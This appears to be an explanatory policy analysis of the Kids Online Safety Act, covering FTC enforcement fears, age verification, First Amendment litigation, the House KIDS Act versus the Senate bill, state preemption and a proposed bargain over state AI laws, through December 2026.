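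Moving enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC addressed the risk that 50 state attorneys general would each apply it differently. EFF still warned in August 2026 that state attorneys general would decide what teenagers may see, although the current bill would not let them sue over that duty. The move also made enforcement of the duty depend on the FTC alone, and the FTC soon changed.

By law the president may remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump removed both Democratic commissioners anyway. That September the Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while her case continued. Even if the old limit applied, a president would still choose the chair and fill seats as terms ended. The groups had relied on a single national enforcer to be more careful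 than the states, and the law does not guarantee that.

By July 2025, GLAAD had moved from neutral to opposed because of the FTC's new leadership, according to Brookings. That month the agency held an event called "The Dangers of Gender-Affirming Care for Minors". Shae Gardner of LGBT Tech, an advocacy group, connected the event to KOSA, arguing that if the FTC says this about the care, "they will say it about gender-affirming content" (Ithier, 2025, in *LGBT Tech Amplifies Concerns Over KOSA in Washington Blade Op-Ed*). By December, GLSEN, which works with LGBTQ students, also opposed the Senate bill.

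Fight for the Future said in *KOSA’s reintroduction is an unforgivable betrayal of LGBTQ youth* (2025) that it had warned Congress about the incoming FTC chair before the new administration took office. When the Commerce Committee approved the bill in August 2026, the group said the duty of care would be "a censorship and surveillance nightmare" under "a Trump FTC" (Fight for the Future, 2026). Senator Edward Markey, who wrote the companion privacy bill, also said he feared KOSA could be used against LGBTQ young people, but he offered to keep working with the sponsors (Senator Edward Markey's office, 2026).

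The sponsors' main answer is the 2025 clause against enforcement based on viewpoint. EFF calls it "a smokescreen", because the FTC would sue the platform, not the user, and the platform can lower its risk only by restricting what users say. EFF's criticism goes too far, since a company could use the clause in court if the FTC's case rested on viewpoint. But the FTC can also open an investigation or send a warning letter, and the clause would do less for a company that quietly changed its feed in response, because no judge would examine the FTC's reasons.

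#### Critics on the right, and the three senators

Conservatives have the same fear about an FTC run by their political opponents. Students for Life, an anti-abortion group, opposed the bill because officials who supported abortion rights could treat the group's message as a threat to girls' mental health. Senator Mike Lee, one of the three senators who voted against the bill in 2024, worried that the agency could suppress political and religious views it disliked by linking them to anxiety or depression.

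Rand Paul objected that the duty was too broad and expected platforms to censor their users rather than risk a lawsuit. He also criticized the advertising rules, saying that minors might be unable to watch golf or the Super Bowl on social media because of the beer and gambling adverts, though they could see the same adverts on television. The bill restricts the adverts rather than the games, but a platform showing a live broadcast might struggle to separate them.

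Ron Wyden credited the sponsors with making misuse of the bill less likely, but voted no because he thought a future administration could still press companies to censor information on gay and transgender people and on reproductive health. He also feared lawsuits against services that offer encryption or anonymity, which young people use to keep their conversations private.

### Would everyone have to prove their age?

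The bill includes a clause stating that it does not require age verification, but critics think the rest of the bill undermines that clause. EFF wrote in *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the duties "only work if online services know which users are minors". A platform has to separate minors from adults, so adults would have to hand over proof of their age too. Thieves could then steal those records, and EFF cited past breaches at age verification providers.

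The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group whose largest funders include Meta and TikTok, told the same committee that the incentive "endangers privacy and free expression for everyone" (CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach* (2026)). TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, had objected to an earlier version, arguing that age checks would violate the right to speak and read anonymously. A coalition of groups that campaign against taxes and regulation also warned that Americans would have to expose personal information to cybercriminals (the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026)).

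Supporters answer that platforms don't need new data. ParentsSOS argues that companies with "some of the most sophisticated data systems in the world" already know well enough which users are children. That is a good reply to the claim that KOSA requires identity checks, but it doesn't remove the incentive to use them. Software that estimates age from behaviour will mistake some adults for teenagers, and an adult who wants the ordinary settings back may have to show an identity document.

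The incentive to check users' ages is probably smaller than EFF suggests, because most of the bill's specific duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. A company would feel pressure to check when it has some evidence that a user is a minor but can't tell whether the FTC would consider it enough. It could avoid part of the problem by giving everyone the protective settings, which is close to EFF's preference for equal privacy protection at every age. But it couldn't extend parental tools, or the parental consent required for children under 13, to everyone.

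### Would the duty of care survive in court?

The First Amendment protects the speech of platforms and of their users, including minors. How strictly a court examines a law depends on what the law does to that speech. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) sets out the possibilities:

- **Rational-basis review** is for laws that do not restrict speech or another fundamental right. The law survives if any "reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it.
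- **Intermediate scrutiny** is for laws that burden speech regardless of its content. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
- **Strict scrutiny** is generally for laws that single out speech by its content. The government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it, and it usually loses.

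The level of scrutiny therefore depends largely on which part of the duty of care a court is considering. If the FTC sued over autoplay that led to compulsive use, it could argue for rational-basis review or, at worst, intermediate scrutiny. A suit over recommendations that worsened an eating disorder would be riskier for the agency, because the company would be liable for the content of its feed, and a judge might apply strict scrutiny.

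Both sides can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. The Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts, which supports the ACLU's view of recommendation systems. But it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave, which might include feeds ranked purely by engagement. The Court also said that blocking a whole law requires showing that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. To block all of KOSA, opponents would have to address how it applies to autoplay and notifications as well as to recommendations.

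The following year, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted some burden on adults, a point KOSA's supporters can cite. But the Texas law concerned material that is obscene for minors, which they have no right to see. Minors do have a right to read about dieting, depression or gender identity. In cases that didn't involve obscenity, some courts have applied strict scrutiny to laws limiting minors' access to platforms and struck those laws down, according to the Congressional Research Service.

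EFF says that federal courts have "largely blocked" state laws on age-appropriate design. Its first example is California's law, which followed the British code that Kidron described to senators in 2021. A federal judge blocked the California law in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful content. It sent most of the other provisions back to the judge to reconsider.

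That ruling is a serious problem for KOSA's sponsors, since a duty to mitigate eating disorders caused by a feed looks much like a duty to reduce harmful content. A September 2025 ruling from the same court is more helpful to them. The court mostly refused to block another California law, which restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. It did block a rule on hiding like counts, because that rule depended on what the platform was displaying. The feed restriction applies regardless of what the posts are about, as do KOSA's rules on autoplay and feed settings.

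The Center for Democracy and Technology calls KOSA's duty of care "likely unconstitutional". Given these rulings, that prediction is fair for recommendations judged by their subject matter but doubtful for autoplay, notifications and rewards. Opponents could also argue that the duty is too vague for companies to know what it forbids. This argument would be stronger against "compulsive usage" than against "reasonable care", which courts are used to applying, because the bill doesn't say when an effect on daily life becomes significant.

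## Why has the House not accepted the Senate bill?

In 2024 House Republican leaders would not hold a vote on KOSA because they thought the duty of care gave the FTC too much power over speech. House Republicans later took the duty out of their own version. The House passed that version in June 2026 as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, and KOSA's Senate sponsors rejected it the same day.

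### How the bill died in 2024

Florida representatives Gus Bilirakis, a Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat, introduced a House companion bill in April 2024. It mostly followed the Senate text but narrowed the duty of care, a change that Perrino (2024) called fundamental in *What's Different About the US House Version*.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee planned to mark up KOSA on 27 June, along with a general data privacy bill that House leaders opposed. IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* cites a Punchbowl News report that Speaker Mike Johnson and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, met the committee's Republicans on the eve of the session without its chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. The committee then cancelled the whole markup. The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition* reported that a spokesperson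 for McMorris Rodgers would not explain why the other bills were dropped too. KOSA seems to have been dropped because of the dispute over the privacy bill.

The committee took up KOSA on 18 September, seven weeks after the Senate vote, and members received a rewritten text only the day before. It applied the duty of care only to social platforms and game companies with $1 billion in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new text dropped mental health disorders and online bullying from the list of harms, and added the promotion of dangerous acts likely to cause death, serious injury or "serious emotional disturbance". The largest companies would have duties if they "knew or should have known" that a user was a minor, and the smallest only if they actually knew.

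Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat, complained that companies would now have to guard only against physical violence and harassment. He was exaggerating, since the list still included sexual exploitation and drug sales. Bilirakis told the committee that he had limited the list to harms the government has a compelling interest in stopping, so that the law would survive in court. Castor called the text "weakened" and asked colleagues to approve it in the hope of strengthening it later. But the text had been negotiated with Republican leaders, and changing it could have lost their support (Axios, *Energy and Commerce advances kids online safety bills*, 2024). The committee approved it by voice vote.

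House leaders still objected to this version. Scalise told The Washington Times (2024) that he did not want to give the Biden administration more ability "to censor conservatives", and ruled out a House vote before the November election. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican who reluctantly voted for the bill, said, "You can’t manipulate algorithms without also manipulating content." The ACLU had made a similar argument about recommendation systems, though it was concerned about different speech.

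Blackburn and Blumenthal tried to answer the Republicans' objections by negotiating a new text with Elon Musk's social network X, which they released on 7 December. Most of the limits in the May 2025 bill, including the foreseeability test and the conditions on depression and anxiety, come from this version. It also had a clause against enforcement based on viewpoint, similar to one in the House committee's text. The sponsors said the changes "should eliminate once and for all the false narrative" that officials would use the bill for censorship (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn, Blumenthal Statement on New ‘X’ Negotiated KOSA Text* (2024)). Musk and Donald Trump Jr. endorsed it.

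Two days later Johnson said that House Republicans would wait to work with the incoming Trump administration. He still thought the requirements might be "overbroad" and lead to censorship of conservatives. Parents had come to the Capitol that day hoping to get KOSA into the year-end spending bill. One of them, Joann Bogard, told The Washington Times (2024) that her 15-year-old son Mason had died after trying a choking challenge that YouTube recommended to him, though he had never searched for it. The House did not vote on the bill, which expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

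### The bill comes back without a House partner

The two senators reintroduced KOSA on 14 May 2025 as S. 1748, with the Senate leaders of both parties, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, as lead cosponsors. The sponsors counted more than 250 supporting organisations. Apple (2025) endorsed the bill in a letter and told The Washington Times (2025) that improvements to children's privacy had helped win its support. But *How The Kids Online Safety Act Has Evolved as Negotiations Ensue* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the text as "essentially identical" to the one negotiated with X. The main change was that KOSA was now separate from the privacy bill, COPPA 2.0.

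In the House, Bilirakis introduced a new version, H.R. 6484, with no duty of care and a shorter list of harms. A subcommittee approved it by 13 votes to 10 on 11 December 2025, and every Democrat present voted no. The roll call published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) shows that they included Castor, who had worked with Bilirakis on the 2024 bill. Democrats objected to the removal of the duty of care, the knowledge standard and the override of state laws, according to IAPP's *COPPA 2.0, KOSA among 18 children's online safety bills advanced*.

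By then the FTC had a Republican majority under a Republican president, so fear of the Biden administration could no longer explain why the House wanted a weaker bill. Bilirakis's argument about the courts or fear of what a later administration might do could still explain it.

On 5 March 2026 the full committee combined KOSA and 11 other measures into the KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, and approved it 28 to 24, with no Democrat voting for it. The package included parental controls for games, messaging and AI chatbots. It also barred states from enforcing their own laws on children's online safety, which was one of the Democrats' main objections.

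Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's Republican chair, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, announced a compromise on 22 June. It added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers, and let states pass stricter laws. On 26 June the negotiators changed the text again, to require platforms to offer controls over features that "encourage" compulsive use rather than features that "result in" it. They also removed a clause protecting encryption from being weakened, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

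The House passed the bill three days later by 267 votes to 117. Leaders had used a fast procedure that requires support from two-thirds of those voting, so the bill needed 256 votes. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who voted yes, told Politico, "It’s not how I would write the bill. But we’re not in the majority" (Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026)).

### What the two texts would do

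The House and Senate bills are both called the Kids Online Safety Act. The table compares the House version with the Senate bill as the Commerce Committee amended it in August 2026, based on the Congressional Research Service's summary.

| | House (part of H.R. 7757) | Senate (S. 1748) |
|---|---|---|
| Core obligation | "Reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address listed harms, suited to the platform's size and complexity | Reasonable care in creating and using design features, to prevent and mitigate listed harms |
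| Harms | Severe threats of physical violence; sexual exploitation and abuse; drugs, tobacco, cannabis, gambling and alcohol; financial harm from deception | These, plus eating and substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and depression and anxiety linked to it |
| Services | Platforms mainly for users' content, where users can find and follow each other and the company uses personal data for advertising or recommendations | Social platforms, online games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are reasonably likely to use |
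| Knowledge that a user is a minor | "Know or should have known" | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by objective circumstances |
| Deadline for answering reports | 10 days for every platform | 10 days, or 21 for platforms with fewer than 10 million monthly users |

The House text requires a company to have a reasonable system for dealing with harms such as drug sales. The Senate text also requires it to take care in designing its features, so the FTC could ask why it built a feed in a particular way. For example, a company might have a good policy on reported drug dealers and still recommend their accounts to teenagers. The Senate text covers those recommendations directly. The House text might cover them too, if a court thought a reasonable policy had to address them.

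The House bill's knowledge standard is not obviously weaker than the Senate's. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to read "should have known" as covering anything that a reasonably diligent person would have learned. A company that avoided finding out users' ages could therefore still be liable. EFF makes the same complaint about age checks against both bills. Only the Senate bill requires the FTC to publish guidance on what counts as knowing.

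The House text also gives the states more power in one respect, because state attorneys general could enforce all of it, including the core obligation, while only the FTC could enforce the duty of care in the Senate bill.

#### The 15-year-old's feed under the House text

Suppose the same girl gives her real birth date to a video app with 15 million US users. The app is probably a covered platform if its users can find and follow each other, but a streaming service that chooses its own programmes would not be.

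An app that knows a user is a minor must let her limit features that encourage compulsive use. These probably include autoplay, and the late change in wording from "result in" to "encourage" makes that easier to argue. The app must also let her leave the personalised feed. According to the *KIDS Act One Pager* from Representative Brett Guthrie's office, the safeguards must start at their most protective level, and platforms may not put minors on a personalised feed by default.

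She would therefore start without the feed that led her from healthy recipes to extreme dieting. If she turned it on and the same thing happened, the Senate bill would let the FTC sue over the recommendations that made her ill. Eating disorders are not on the House bill's list, so the app would need no policy on them, and neither the FTC nor her state could sue over those recommendations under this part of the law.

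Bilirakis said after the House vote that "One troubling post should not turn into a constant stream" of content about depression, suicide or eating disorders. The House text relies on defaults and user controls to prevent that. These would protect many children who never change a setting but do little for a child who wants recommendations and gets harmful ones.

Under the House bill, if someone tried to sell drugs to a minor through an app, the minor's state attorney general could sue the company for lacking a reasonable policy on such sales. The Senate bill would leave that enforcement to the FTC. An app with 8 million users would also need a yearly audit under the House bill but would be exempt under the Senate bill.

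### Would states and families lose their cases?

Pallone defended the compromise, telling the House, "The KIDS Act is a floor, not the ceiling." He said he had written the language on state law so that states could pass stronger laws, including a duty of care. Castor, who had voted against the December text, supported the June bill and said it preserved parents' ability to go to court. Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote in support of the KIDS Act on the day of the vote, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

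Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the House bill would let companies win dismissal of lawsuits like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. In the California case, a woman won damages from Meta and YouTube over features that her lawyers called addictive. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* quotes Blumenthal's broader objection: "Preemption should not be a part of it, period."

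The text favours Pallone on this point. It overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, and it expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, along with state laws that give minors greater protection. The California suit looks like the kind of claim those clauses protect. Cantwell's worry has some basis, because courts can also find a conflict when a state law obstructs the purposes of a federal one. Companies would have every reason to argue that, though they would first have to overcome the clauses preserving state law.

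New York's attorney general and 44 others had warned in May that the KIDS Act could limit the states' power to protect children. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, said their warning was a major reason she voted no. But they wrote it before the June compromise, which changed the part on state law.

Pallone's argument has a different weakness. A state's duty of care protects only children in that state, and companies will challenge each state law under the First Amendment. Blackburn wants one strong national rule. After the vote, she and Blumenthal called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" and said they would not approve it (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026).

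The technology industry mostly preferred the House text but still disliked it. NetChoice, a trade group, called it "a real effort to improve upon the disastrous censorship regime" in the Senate, but said it would still fail under the First Amendment.

### The bargain over AI laws

While the House worked on its compromise, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House, which wanted Congress to override state laws on artificial intelligence. Under the plan described in Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, the administration would support KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their voice and likeness. In return, Congress would preempt some state AI laws. Blackburn said the White House had signalled support for the duty of care.

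She was an unlikely partner because, in an earlier fight over state AI laws, she had negotiated a shorter and narrower ban on them and then withdrawn her support a day later, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. Her office promised that the new deal would not include "blanket preemption" of laws on AI or child safety.

Because of the bargain, the president might press House Republicans to accept KOSA's duty of care, a prospect the bill had lacked in 2024. The bargain also threatened the bill's support elsewhere. Blumenthal warned against the White House "forming an alliance with big tech", and Cantwell saw no need to tie child safety to "bad AI policy". Children's groups disliked giving up state laws, and White House officials disagreed among themselves about how many of those laws to override. The House had left AI preemption out of the KIDS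 Act.

#### Meta changes its position

Meta helped stop KOSA in 2024 and kept opposing it in 2025, but reportedly dropped its opposition in June 2026. According to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026), this was part of a deal that would override state AI regulation and require Apple's and Google's app stores to verify ages.

A source described another condition to Reuters. Meta had proposed wording that would make online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" for all claims over the safety or privacy of minors online, according to *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal. Meta was facing thousands of such suits. Its spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, said the provision "does not extinguish existing lawsuits" and was not blanket immunity. Julia Duncan of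 the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, replied that the provision would end every case still pending when the law took effect. The sentence Reuters quoted makes no exception for pending cases, which supports Duncan's reading. Blackburn's spokesperson said her office had not seen the language and "would never consider it".

Apple, X and OpenAI had already endorsed the Senate bill. Fight for the Future's *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026) argued that the companies' support should make the bill's well-meaning backers hesitate, and that Meta really wanted AI preemption. Josh Golin of Fairplay, which supports KOSA, also thought Meta was bargaining, and said the company would accept the duty of care if it got its "pound of flesh in return", according to Axios. If so, Meta's change of position is better evidence of how much it values immunity or preemption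 than of how much KOSA would burden it.

#### The White House meeting of 20 July

President Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, on 20 July but did not endorse the package. Politico's sources said that Cruz doubted it could pass the Senate, while Punchbowl later reported that he would back it (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). The House and Senate then had 33 shared working days left on the year's calendar.

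### From the August vote to December 2026

The Commerce Committee approved S. 1748 by a unanimous voice vote on 5 August, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The vote sent the bill to the full Senate with its duty of care intact. The Senate had received the KIDS Act on 13 July, so senators now had two different bills before them. The House had voted only on the KIDS Act.

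Three weeks later Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars and change its products to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. A Meta official said of KOSA, "We didn't get there this Congress", but added that the settlement would lead "to basically the same place". That may be partly true for Meta's users, but the settlement's safety measures last only ten years and do not currently bind other social media companies, as Blackburn pointed out in *After Meta’s Historic Settlement, Congress Must Protect Children Online*.

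The House meanwhile moved on to other measures. According to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026), a subcommittee approved a bill on 1 September that would require parental consent before social media platforms process the data of users under 16. The subcommittee had first removed a proposed ban on children's accounts.

When Congress returned for its last weeks after the November elections, the annual defence bill was the one obvious way to pass unfinished legislation. The Senate's package of amendments included a child-protection measure other than KOSA. According to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, this was a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly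 facilitated the abuse. By early December the full Senate had apparently not voted on S. 1748, although Thune, who controls the Senate's calendar, is a cosponsor.

Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee on 3 November and must resign from the Senate to take office in January. Either she or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will appoint her successor, depending on when she resigns, according to *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (Skinner, 2026). Both bills expire when this Congress ends in early January. If neither becomes law by then, Blumenthal will need a new Republican partner to reintroduce KOSA.
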